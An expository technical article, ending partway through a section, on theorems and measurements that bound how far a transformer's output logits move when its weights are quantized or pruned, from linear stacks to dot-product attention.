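# Bounding how much a transformer's output changes when its weights are quantized or pruned

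## Background: weight compression and what an output bound promises

Weight compression replaces a trained neural network's weights, the numbers it stores, with nearby numbers that take less memory. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of permitted values. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Language models have billions of weights, so the savings are large. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) describe about 4 bits per weight as the standard target where memory is tight, compared with 16 bits in an ordinary checkpoint. They also cite accuracy losses of 3 to 5% on some complex tasks at 4 bits.

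Developers mostly judge a compressed model by its benchmark results, which cover only the questions in the benchmark. A bound on the output change would cover every input in a stated set. It is a proof that, on each of those inputs, the compressed model's next-token scores stay within some distance of the original model's. Such a proof naturally starts from the size of the weight change, which anyone who has both models can compute. Some bound is easy to prove, but it is hard to get one small enough to be useful.

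### From tokens to logits

A decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of d numbers; d = 4096 is a common width. That vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every transformer block adds its output. Writing v for the residual stream, each block makes two additions:

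v ← v + Attention(Norm(v))

v ← v + FeedForward(Norm(v))

Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. For a matrix X with one row per token, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write it as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d_K) V, with Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V,

where d_K is the width of the query and key vectors. Each entry of QKᵀ is a dot product that measures how well one token's query matches another token's key. Softmax exponentiates a row of these scores and divides by their sum, which leaves positive weights that add up to one, and the token then receives the matching weighted average of the rows of V. A decoder gives later tokens a weight of zero. Real models run several such "heads" side by side and mix their results with a further matrix, W_O. The feed-forward layer treats each token alone: it multiplies by a large matrix, applies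 a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies by another large matrix.

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The common version is RMSNorm, which *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) defines as

RMSNorm(v) = g ⊙ v / √(mean of the squared entries of v + ε).

The gain g is a learned vector that multiplies the result entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) sets out this "pre-norm" layout, in which the query, key and value matrices and the first feed-forward matrices are all applied to normalised vectors. The final output matrix is too. It has one row uᵢ for each token in the vocabulary and multiplies the final normalised vector h, so token i's logit is the dot product uᵢ·h. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding skips this step, takes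 the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### Rounding and pruning as changes to a matrix

Almost all of a transformer's weights are in the matrices just listed. Compression replaces such a matrix W with a matrix Ŵ of the same shape, and the weight perturbation is the difference, ΔW = Ŵ − W.

Round-to-nearest is the simplest quantizer. As Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025) describe it in *OptRot*, it moves every weight to the closest point on a grid of 2ᵇ evenly spaced values, where b is the number of bits and the grid is scaled so that the largest weight fits. If s is the step between neighbouring grid points, no weight moves by more than s/2. A grid that fits the weights more tightly has a smaller step. In an example from Helcig and colleagues, the weights lie between −0.8 and 1.2. A symmetric grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, so with 4 bits (16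 values, 15 gaps) its step is 0.16 and a weight can move by up to 0.08. A grid that covers only the occupied range has a step of about 0.133, which reduces the largest possible move to 0.067. One large outlier widens the step for every weight on the grid, so quantizers usually give each small group of weights its own scale.

The half-step rule applies to round-to-nearest on an evenly spaced grid. GPTQ, a popular quantizer that is usually more accurate than round-to-nearest, rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error made so far. It then rounds the adjusted values, so a final weight can be more than half a step from its original value. Floating-point grids have steps that widen with the size of the number. In the 8-bit format E4M3, for example, rounding moves a weight by up to about one sixteenth of its magnitude. In each of these cases, ΔW is still the difference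 between two known matrices.

Pruning sets a weight to zero, so the corresponding entry of ΔW is the negative of the original weight, and all other entries are zero. If pruning removes only weights with magnitude below some threshold, that threshold bounds the magnitude of every entry of ΔW, as s/2 does for rounding.

### Norms and Lipschitz constants

Relating a change in weights to a change in outputs requires a measure of size for vectors and a matching one for matrices. The usual choices for vectors are the Euclidean length and the largest absolute entry. The operator norm of a weight change ΔW, written ‖ΔW‖, is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector, so ‖ΔW x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖ for every x. If vectors are measured by Euclidean length, the operator norm is the largest singular value. If they are measured by their largest absolute entry, it is the largest row sum of absolute values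 (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*).

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to nonlinear functions. It is the smallest K such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. The function tanh(x) has a Lipschitz constant because its slope never exceeds 1, but the exponential has none because its slope grows without limit.

A local Lipschitz constant, which covers only a stated region of inputs, is often far smaller than the constant over all inputs and so gives a tighter bound. For RMSNorm, *Hista and Numca* (2026) bounds the constant over all inputs by the largest gain divided by √ε, which is 1,000 when the gain is 1 and ε is one millionth. RMSNorm stretches vectors by about that much only when they are very close to zero. On vectors whose root-mean-square entry is at least 1, RMSNorm divides by at least 1, and its constant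 there is at most 1. Using the local constant requires a proof that the vectors stay in the region.

Lipschitz constants bound how much a function's output changes when its input changes, whereas compression changes the weights. However, a change to one weight matrix can be treated as a change to the input of everything downstream. If only one matrix W is compressed, by a change ΔW, and the original and compressed models are given the same text, the matrix receives the same vector x in both. Its output then moves by ΔW x, a distance of at most ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖. Everything downstream is the same function in both models, so if that function has Lipschitz constant K, the logits move by at most K ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖. This argument does not extend directly to a whole transformer, because errors accumulate from layer to layer when every matrix is compressed, and dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant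 over all inputs.

### One known change, or a whole box of them

A worst-case bound holds for every input in a given set. Some bounds must also hold for every weight perturbation in a given set, and this task differs from the first more than it seems to.

Given the compressed checkpoint, we know ΔW and can compute its operator norm. A guarantee that we want before choosing the quantizer, or that must survive any later re-rounding, has to cover a box of possible ΔW, in which each entry can lie anywhere between −s/2 and s/2 independently of the rest. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives bounds on the margin between two classes that hold for every weight matrix in such a box.

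For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the worst member of the box has every entry equal to s/2. It maps the length-1 vector whose entries are all 1/64 to a vector whose entries are all 4096 × s/2 × 1/64 = 32s. That output has length 32s × 64 = 2048s. No member of the box has a larger operator norm, because an operator norm never exceeds the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is also at most 2048s. The worst-case theorem that Gadhikar and colleagues prove for round-to-nearest contains the same factor. Once their definitions are substituted, it limits a layer's average squared error to (s/2)² times the number of entries in W, times the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. For a 4096 by 4096 W, the square root of the product of the first two factors is 2048s.

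Rounding errors are very unlikely to all have the same sign. If each error is instead independent and uniform between −s/2 and s/2, its standard deviation is s/√12, about 0.289s. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) states the Bai–Yin law, which applies to large matrices with independent entries of mean zero and variance one. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, it puts the largest singular value near √4096 + √4096 = 128. Multiplying this by the standard deviation gives about 37s for the error matrix, some 55 times less than the 2048s reached when every error is s/2 with the same sign. The ratio grows with the square root of the width.

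The figure of 37s rests on conventional assumptions about rounding errors. *WUSH* (2025) models an integer quantizer as the true value plus independent uniform noise, and *KBBQ* (2026) lists unbiased, uncorrelated errors among the field's standard assumptions. But ordinary rounding is deterministic, so fixed weights give fixed errors. Some quantizers add random noise, called dither, to each number before rounding it. Even then, *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition* (2024) notes that the exact error distribution is not fully understood when the quantizer leaves the noise in, and for easier analysis assumes a quantizer that subtracts it afterwards. Measurements on a real model give the assumptions some support. *LQER* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2024) plotted the singular values of the 3-bit rounding error in a linear layer of OPT-1.3B, an open language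 model, and found a shape like the one random-matrix theory predicts. In most layers the singular values decayed slowly, so the error was not concentrated in a few directions. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang et al., 2026) reaches the same qualitative conclusion using a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits the probability of large deviations. It shows that if the errors are independent, the norm of the error matrix does not grow in proportion to its dimensions.

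For a finished checkpoint, one can compute ‖ΔW‖ directly, so none of this modelling is necessary. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so a strict proof has to add an allowance for the remaining error. The random model is useful for predicting the result. Its predictions deserve less confidence for pruning, because pruning errors are copies of trained weights and inherit whatever structure those weights have.

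The gain from treating rounding errors as random also depends on the norm. If the norm is the largest absolute row sum, the worst error matrix in the box again has norm 2048s, but independent uniform errors still give a little over 1024s, because absolute values cannot cancel. A method that tracks the largest entry of each vector and takes absolute values at each step therefore gains a factor of about two from the randomness of rounding, compared with 55 for the Euclidean norm.

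A guarantee that covers a whole set of weight changes needs no new proof when a hardware fault or a later round of pruning stays inside that set. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, identify weights in the output matrix that can be pruned or flipped in sign, in any permitted combination, without altering any prediction on a declared set of inputs. These edits are easier to bound than edits to earlier layers because a weight in the output matrix affects a logit through one product with a known hidden vector, and no later layer can magnify the effect. Outside the declared inputs, the guarantee weakens to a bound on the probability that some permitted combination changes a prediction.

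### Half the margin

The logit margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit, connects a bound on logit changes to the text a model produces. If every logit moves by less than half the margin, the top token stays on top, because even if the highest logit falls while another rises, their combined movement is less than the gap between them. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to set a training target. The 99.9th percentile of its measured logit shifts from changes in batching was 0.25, so the target margin is 0.5.

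*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) proves a slightly sharper version. The spread of the logit changes has to stay below the margin, where the spread is the largest change minus the smallest, counting falls as negative. If every logit rises by 3, the spread is zero, and the ranking and probabilities don't change. The spread is never more than twice the largest absolute change, so the half-margin rule follows.

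Wu and Xu measured margins on 500 questions put to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. The median margin at the first generated token was 2.31, and a tenth of the prompts had margins of 0.35 or less. They then rounded every linear-layer weight to 8-bit floating point and ran the arithmetic in 16 bits. Compared with a 32-bit reference, the largest change in any logit averaged 0.97 and reached 2.34 on the worst prompt. The top token changed on 22 of the 500 prompts. All 22 had a margin below 1, although a uniform guarantee based on the worst observed change of 2.34 would require a margin above 4.68. The half-margin rule is sufficient but far from necessary, because it uses the largest change among all 152,064 logits and assumes that the logits of the top token and the runner-up change by that amount in opposite directions.

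The rule extends from one token to a whole text by induction. Both models start from the same prompt. If they have produced the same tokens so far, they have the same prefix, and the bound applies to it. If the margin there is more than twice the bound, both models choose the same next token. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) uses this induction step in its analysis of greedy decoding. Only the prefixes in the original model's output need to be checked, and these are all available before compression. If the smallest margin among them is more than twice the bound, both models produce the same text.

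For example, if the original model refuses a dangerous request under greedy decoding, and the bound is less than half the margin at every token of the refusal, the compressed model refuses in the same words. Wu and Xu mention refusal as a decision near which a quantized model can answer differently. The bound guarantees only that the outputs match, so the compressed model also repeats the original's mistakes. The guarantee covers only inputs for which someone has established both the bound and the margins.

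Without the condition, one changed token can change the text that follows. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats, a much smaller change than 4-bit rounding. The outputs differed on 59 problems. The median margin where they diverged was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 on comparable prompts where the formats agreed. Of the 59 pairs, 24 differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

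The guarantee is weaker for sampled text. Wu and Xu show that, at temperature 1, the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens) is at most half the largest logit change. Helcig and colleagues treat a model as practically indistinguishable from its original when the two distributions share 99% of their probability on average. A proved limit of 0.02 on every logit change would guarantee that overlap at each position, if we ignore that their measure covers only the most likely tokens. However, the distances can add up over a long text. After 100 tokens at 0.01 each, the sum is 1, which is the largest possible distance, so the bound no longer guarantees any similarity.

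### When a bound is vacuous

If two transformers have the same final layers, there is a maximum distance between their logits, whatever their other weights. A bound that is no smaller than this maximum is correct but useless. The maximum is easy to calculate because of the final normalisation.

Before applying its gain g, RMSNorm produces a vector of d entries whose squares average at most 1, so the vector's length is at most √d. Multiplying by the gain increases that length by at most a factor of max|g|. The final hidden vector h therefore has length at most R = √d × max|g|, however large the residual stream is. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that LayerNorm also limits each token's size independently of the scale of its input.

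Suppose compression leaves the output matrix and the final gain alone. The two hidden vectors h and h′ both lie within R of the origin, so they are at most 2R apart, and token i's logit changes by

|uᵢ·h′ − uᵢ·h| ≤ 2R ‖uᵢ‖.

A bound of 2R‖uᵢ‖ or more on the change in that logit is vacuous, because it would hold even if someone replaced every transformer block with random numbers. If compression also changes the output matrix or the gain, the ceiling is R‖uᵢ‖ + R′‖u′ᵢ‖, where the primed quantities come from the compressed model.

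Suppose d = 4096, the gain is 1 throughout and the output rows have length 1. Then R is 64 and the ceiling is 128. Each logit lies between −64 and 64, so the margin, which is the difference between two logits, cannot exceed 128, and half of it cannot exceed 64. A proved bound of 100 would be non-vacuous but therefore could not certify any token on any input. To protect the median prompt in Wu and Xu's sample, where half the margin is about 1.16, a bound would have to be about a hundredth of the ceiling.

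## Theorems for a stack of layers

When compression changes every matrix in a model, each layer introduces its own error and also transforms the errors it receives. Nearly all the theorems for this case bound the change in the output by a sum over layers, in which each term is the layer's own error multiplied by the most that the rest of the network could magnify it.

### The exact error in a linear stack

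Consider n weight matrices applied one after another, with nothing nonlinear between them. At layer k the original model computes xₖ = Wₖ xₖ₋₁ and the compressed model computes x̂ₖ = Ŵₖ x̂ₖ₋₁. Write eₖ for the error x̂ₖ − xₖ. Since Ŵₖ = Wₖ + ΔWₖ,

eₖ = Wₖ eₖ₋₁ + ΔWₖ x̂ₖ₋₁.

The old error passes through the original weights, and the layer adds ΔWₖ times the input it receives in the compressed model. Nothing here is approximate. Both models start from the same input, so e₀ = 0, and repeated substitution gives

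eₙ = Σₖ Wₙ ⋯ Wₖ₊₁ ΔWₖ x̂ₖ₋₁.

Suppose each matrix is a single number, with W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 3, and compression changes them to 2.1 and 2.9. On the input 1, the original model outputs 6 and the compressed model outputs 6.09. The recurrence gives the same difference of 0.09. The first layer's error of 0.1 grows to 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the second layer adds −0.1 × 2.1 = −0.21.

To get a bound from the identity, replace every matrix and vector by its norm:

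‖eₙ‖ ≤ Σₖ ‖Wₙ‖ ⋯ ‖Wₖ₊₁‖ ‖ΔWₖ‖ ‖x̂ₖ₋₁‖.

In the small example this gives 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51, because norms are never negative and so the two errors can no longer cancel. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin, 2025) proves that the inequality still holds with a nonlinear function after each matrix, provided that the function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and maps zero to zero, and that the two networks have the same biases. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets both conditions on the function.

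For one input, we can run the compressed model and measure each ‖x̂ₖ₋₁‖. A guarantee over many inputs also needs an upper bound on these norms. In a plain stack, that bound is another product of norms, taken over the earlier layers. Pre-norm transformers avoid this product because normalisation bounds the norm of the vector that enters each branch.

### Swapping one layer at a time

The same argument works for layers of any kind. Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026) set it out using hybrid networks in *When Bits Break Recourse*. They study whether advice on how to reverse a classifier's decision still works after quantization, so they need to bound how far the logits move.

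Let hybrid k be the network whose first k layers are compressed and whose remaining layers are original. Hybrid 0 is the original model and hybrid n is the compressed one. The output change is therefore, again exactly, the sum of the n changes in output from one hybrid to the next.

Now compare hybrid k − 1 with hybrid k. They are the same up to layer k, so layer k receives x̂ₖ₋₁ in both. Its original and compressed versions give outputs that differ by some distance δₖ, the layer's local error. After that, both hybrids apply the same original layers. If layer j has Lipschitz constant Kⱼ, those layers can magnify the difference by at most Kₖ₊₁ × ⋯ × Kₙ. Adding the steps gives

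‖output change‖ ≤ Σₖ δₖ Kₖ₊₁ ⋯ Kₙ.

With linear layers, Kⱼ is ‖Wⱼ‖ and δₖ is at most ‖ΔWₖ‖ ‖x̂ₖ₋₁‖, which recovers the earlier inequality. A "layer" can also be a whole transformer block if its Kⱼ is finite, which requires bounded inputs for blocks with attention.

The order in which we swap layers determines which activations and constants the bound uses. Starting from the input end, as above, we measure local errors on the compressed model's activations and use the original layers' constants. Starting from the output end, we measure local errors on the original model's activations, which are available before compression, but must use the compressed layers' constants. Combining the activations from one order with the constants from the other does not guarantee a valid bound. Yahyati and colleagues point out that using the original model's activations in their formula, which is convenient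 in practice, gives only a first-order approximation.

The argument also extends to networks whose layers branch and merge. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses a version for these networks that holds with a stated probability.

### Residual connections and depth

A transformer block has two sub-blocks, each of which computes x + F(x), where x is the residual stream and F is the branch added to it. If F has Lipschitz constant L, the sub-block's outputs are at most 1 + L times as far apart as its inputs, because the x term keeps the original distance and F adds at most L times that distance. The factor 1 + L is greater than 1 unless F is constant.

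A model with 32 transformer blocks has 64 of these sub-blocks. If every branch has L = 0.5, the product of the factors is 1.5⁶⁴, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹. With L = 1 it is 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

These numbers make the bound useless even for tiny weight changes. Suppose L = 0.5, every sub-block has the same local error δ, and the final normalisation does not stretch distances. The layer-swapping sum is then δ × (1.5⁶⁴ − 1)/0.5, or about 3.7 × 10¹¹ δ. With the earlier ceiling of 128 on any logit change, the bound is vacuous once δ reaches about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding a single number between 1 and 2 to the standard 32-bit format can change it by 6 × 10⁻⁸. The bound would therefore be vacuous even for a model whose only error was 32-bit rounding of the residual stream, let alone one with 4-bit weights.

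Branches would have to be very weak to prevent this growth. With L = 1/64, the whole product is only 2.7, but each branch's output can then change by at most 1/64 as much as its input. Researchers have also trained transformers with residual connections redesigned to stop the growth.

### Where the slack comes from

The recurrence and the layer-swapping identity are exact, so all the slack in the bounds comes from replacing vectors and matrices with their norms. An operator norm does not specify which vector a matrix stretches most or where the result points. The product ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ equals ‖W₂W₁‖ only if W₁ maps the vector it stretches most to the direction that W₂ stretches most.

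The product of the layers' norms can far exceed the most that the stack can stretch a vector. Let W₁ multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and let W₂ do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product of norms is 100, but applying both returns every vector unchanged, so the true factor is 1.

Random matrices show how this mismatch grows with depth. Take 64 independent 4096 × 4096 matrices whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/4096. By the Bai–Yin law, each has an operator norm near 2, so the product of the norms is again about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The operator norm of the product matrix is only about 13, according to the Fuss–Catalan law, which describes the singular values of such products. Multiplying a vector chosen in advance by all 64 matrices leaves its expected squared length unchanged. The product of the norms can therefore overestimate the norm of the product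 by eighteen orders of magnitude even when the weights have no unusual structure. Trained weights are not random, so these figures do not carry over to a language model.

Residual sub-blocks have the same problem. The factor 1 + L is reached only if the branch's response points in the same direction as the incoming difference. If the response were always perpendicular to the difference and still L times as long, the factor would be √(1 + L²). Over 64 sub-blocks with L = 0.5, these smaller factors multiply to about 1,260, compared with 1.9 × 10¹¹ for 1 + L.

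The bounds on the local errors also have slack, but much less. With the random rounding errors described earlier, the error matrix has norm 37s, where s is the rounding step, but it multiplies the length of a typical vector by about 18.5s. This factor of two does not compound, because each term of the sum contains just one ΔWₖ, whereas the slack in the later layers' constants multiplies from layer to layer.

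In a linear stack, we could avoid the second problem by multiplying the later matrices together and computing the norm of the product. A nonlinear network has no such matrix, because the linear map that best describes the later layers changes with the input.

### Deterministic bounds for quantized ReLU networks

Perhaps a cleverer proof could remove the exponential growth. For one well-studied class of networks it cannot. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2022), in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*, consider fully connected ReLU networks with n layers, at most W neurons per layer, and matrices with operator norm at most r, where r is at least 1. If no weight differs by more than η between two such networks, their outputs on a bounded set of inputs differ by at most

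c W n² rⁿ⁻¹ η,

where c depends on the input set and on the choice of norm. They also construct pairs of networks whose outputs differ by nearly c′ n rⁿ⁻¹ η, for another constant c′. The two results are a factor of about Wn apart, and whether that gap can close is an open question. But the exponential part is the same in both, so it is a real property of the class.

For quantization, the number of bits per weight must therefore grow in proportion to depth. Suppose r = 2, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output error is the largest absolute change in any output entry. A quantizer that rounds down to an evenly spaced grid then needs a step of at most 0.1/2⁶³, about 10⁻²⁰, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for every 64-layer network in the class. Covering weights between −2 and 2 at that spacing takes nearly 70 bits per weight. Each further layer adds at least one bit.

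The lower bound applies to the worst networks in the class, and a trained network may not be one of them. But any proof that relies only on a shared upper limit for the layers' norms still gives an exponentially large bound whenever that limit is above 1. A better bound has to use more information about the particular network.

Houache and colleagues' theorem replaces the largest norm r with a kind of geometric mean of the layers' norms, and Wn² with the sum of the layers' widths. For convolutional layers, which apply a small filter across an image, only the filter's size and its number of input channels count towards the width. They tested the theorem on three image classifiers, with batch normalisation removed so that the theorem would apply.

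| Network | Layers | Largest layer norm | Mean norm in the new bound | Reduction in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | about 84 | about 44 | 10⁸ |
| ResNet50 | 50 | about 108 | about 37 | 10²⁷ |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | about 101 | about 9 | 10⁵⁶ |

The improvement is largest for MobileNetV2 because most of its layers have small norms, and the old bound used the largest norm for every layer. MobileNetV2's bound falls from 10¹⁰⁹ to 10⁵³, compared with 10⁴⁰ to 10³² for ResNet18. The measured output error was at most around 10³, so both new bounds remain far too large to use. A mean norm of 9 across 53 layers still contributes a factor of 9⁵², about 4 × 10⁴⁹.

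The bounds follow the measured error's trend as the number of bits changes, since both shrink with the rounding step. They capture less of the effect of the rounding method. In the same experiments, rounding to the nearest grid point reached the original accuracy with about four fewer bits than rounding down. Rounding to the nearest point halves the largest possible weight change, which explains one of those bits. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because errors from rounding down all have the same sign and therefore accumulate, which a bound based on the largest weight change does not account for.

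Neither theorem covers attention. Gonon and colleagues' version extends to other Lipschitz activation functions and to pooling. It also extends to skip connections and convolutions if one rewrites them as fully connected layers, though the authors expect this to give poor bounds.

### Measuring the change along paths

Another weakness of all these bounds is that they depend on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying the weights entering a ReLU neuron by 100 and dividing the weights leaving it by 100 doesn't change the network's function, but it changes the norms of its weight matrices and therefore the bound. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, show that such rescaling can make the older bounds arbitrarily bad.

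Their remedy is to compare paths instead of individual weights. A path runs from an input, or from a neuron with a bias, through the network to an output. Its value is the product of the weights along it. If a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, the path through them has value 6, and it still has value 6 after we rescale the weights to 200 and 0.03. Let Φ(θ) be the list of all path values for a network with weights θ. For two ReLU networks with weights θ and θ′, the theorem says that the sum of the absolute output changes on an input x is at most

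max(‖x‖, 1) × ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

where ‖x‖ is the largest absolute entry of x and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. No weight may have opposite signs in the two networks, although either copy may be zero. Some networks and inputs reach the limit exactly. For fully connected networks, the path distance is also never more than the corresponding expression in layer norms.

A deep network has too many paths to list, but the sum of their absolute values can be computed in a single forward pass. In a plain network without biases, one replaces each weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones and adds up the outputs. When compression only shrinks weights towards zero, every path value shrinks too, so the path distance is the original network's sum minus the compressed network's sum. This applies to all pruning and to quantization that always rounds towards zero. Computing one such sum for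 ResNet18 took 15 milliseconds.

Rounding to the nearest value raises some weights and lowers others. The theorem still applies if no weight changes sign, but the difference between the two sums is then only a lower bound on the path distance. A sound guarantee needs the paper's looser upper bound instead. GPTQ's adjustments can flip the sign of a small weight. In that case, one can set the flipped weights to zero in an intermediate network and add the bounds for the two steps.

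The theorem suggests a way to choose which weights to prune. Each weight's score is the total absolute value of the paths that run through it, and the output changes by at most the sum of the removed weights' scores, multiplied by max(‖x‖, 1). Gonon and colleagues pruned between 10% and 80% of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained. The final accuracy matched that of ordinary magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. When they first rescaled the neurons at random, magnitude pruning selected different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, but the path-based method selected the same weights as before. The theorem bounds only the output change caused by pruning itself, so it does not cover the retrained model.

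Path values remove the dependence on scaling, but the bound is still loose for other reasons. Two paths with values 6 and −6 may cancel in the network's output, but the absolute values of their changes add up in ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁. The method also doesn't cover attention, which the researchers explicitly exclude. It relies on a ReLU network being linear for a fixed set of active neurons, whereas the weights that attention uses to mix tokens vary continuously with the input.

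### Bounds that include attention

Theorems that cover attention come mainly from generalization theory, the study of how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A common technique is to count the meaningfully different functions an architecture can express. To do this, one lays a fine grid over the possible weights and shows that moving to the nearest grid point barely changes the output. That requires a parameter-Lipschitz bound, a limit on output change per unit of weight change, which is also what we need to bound the effect of quantization.

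Several papers from 2026 derive such bounds for transformers with softmax attention. *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* takes two transformers whose weights differ by at most δ and splits the change in each block's output into a parameter error and an input error, as in the recurrence above. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* does a similar calculation for blocks with residual connections. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber) covers stacked blocks with multi-head attention and next-token prediction.

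*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) covers the broadest range of inputs. It proves that, if the weights stay in a closed and bounded set, the same constant works for every input string of every length. The constant doesn't depend on string length because attention takes a weighted average of value vectors, and the norm of an average is at most the largest norm among the vectors. The constant is still a product over all the network's components.

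These constants can be enormous. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) gives one explicitly for an encoder with just two blocks:

612,128 × P⁴ × D²² × M²⁵,

where the input is P vectors of D entries each and no weight exceeds M in size. For P = D = 10 and M = 1, this is about 6 × 10³¹. In *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026), an error at one layer picks up a factor of L_σ B_c B_v (1 + 4B_QK) at each later layer. Here L_σ is the activation function's Lipschitz constant and the B terms are limits on the norms of weight matrices, with B_QK for the combined query and key matrix. Even if every one of these limits is 1, the factor is 5, and 32 layers multiply an error by up to 2.3 × 10²².

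Constants this large are acceptable in generalization theory because the bounds depend only on their logarithms. The number of distinct functions grows as a power of the constant, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. A constant of 6 × 10³¹ therefore adds only about 73 per parameter to the logarithm. A guarantee about a compressed model has to multiply the weight change by the constant itself, so a proof that is adequate for generalization can give a bound too large to be useful for compression.

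Most of these results also hold for every transformer whose weights are within some size limit, and use no other information about the trained model. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) reflects trained weights more closely by giving each layer its own limits on the operator norm and on the overall spread of singular values, with separate limits for the query-key, value and feed-forward matrices.

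Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, provide a rare direct measurement of how much looseness the analysis itself adds. They built a small transformer by hand, with two attention layers, one feed-forward layer and no normalisation, and studied how it behaves when random noise perturbs its weights. Their generalization guarantee became non-vacuous only at about 2 × 10⁹ training examples when they used a purely mathematical limit on part of the noise's effect, but 8,192 examples were enough when they used a measured limit instead. They call the mathematical limit overly conservative and regard its looseness as a limitation of their current proof.

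### A machine-checked version

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) states the layer-swapping theorem for transformer blocks and proves it in Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the outputs of two versions of each block k differ by at most εₖ on every input, and both versions of every block have known Lipschitz constants, then the outputs of the full models differ by at most the sum of the εₖ, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks.

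Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the conditions, but not that a real model meets them. Andric says it is not yet possible to prove that all blocks of a real transformer have a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a useful norm, and treats this condition as a modelling assumption. The theorem also needs error bounds that hold for every input, but the block errors were measured on a finite set of prompts. Each measurement comes with a certificate that lets others rerun it and check that the files have not changed, but the certificate does not bound the error on other prompts.

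The experiments also do not test compression. BlockCert replaces each block with a surrogate that has the same architecture and an exact copy of the original weights, so any difference in output comes from numerical details of the two implementations. For GPT-2 small, the average error in the certified blocks was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For TinyLlama, replacing the blocks changed perplexity by about 0.00006 on a set of stress prompts. Yet the residual streams of the two TinyLlama versions differed by as much as 2.13, so the distance between residual streams can be a poor guide to the change in predictions.

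The same theorem could apply to quantized blocks in place of the copies. In a pre-norm transformer, normalisation makes it possible to obtain a finite εₖ that holds for every input. The Lipschitz constants are harder to obtain. Andric certified local constants for some of TinyLlama's feed-forward layers, but a bound on the whole model also needs constants for attention.

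## Theorems for dot-product self-attention

The layer-swapping sum needs a finite Lipschitz constant for every block, but dot-product self-attention does not have one over all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved this for every p-norm, including Euclidean length and the largest absolute entry. Finite constants exist when the tokens have limited size, as they do in a real model, but these constants are large.

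### The proof in one dimension

The proof is easiest to follow when each token xᵢ is a single number. The attention weight Pᵢⱼ of token i on token j is then proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ), where a is the product of the query and key weights. If the value weight is 1, the output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Let the tokens be 0, t and −t, and let a = 1. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it gives each a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If it moves to a nearby value x, its scores become x², xt and −xt, and its output becomes

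y = (x e^(x²) + t e^(xt) − t e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt)).

The slope of this function at x = 0 is 2t²/3 + 1/3. That is 67 when t = 10 and 6,667 when t = 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for every t.

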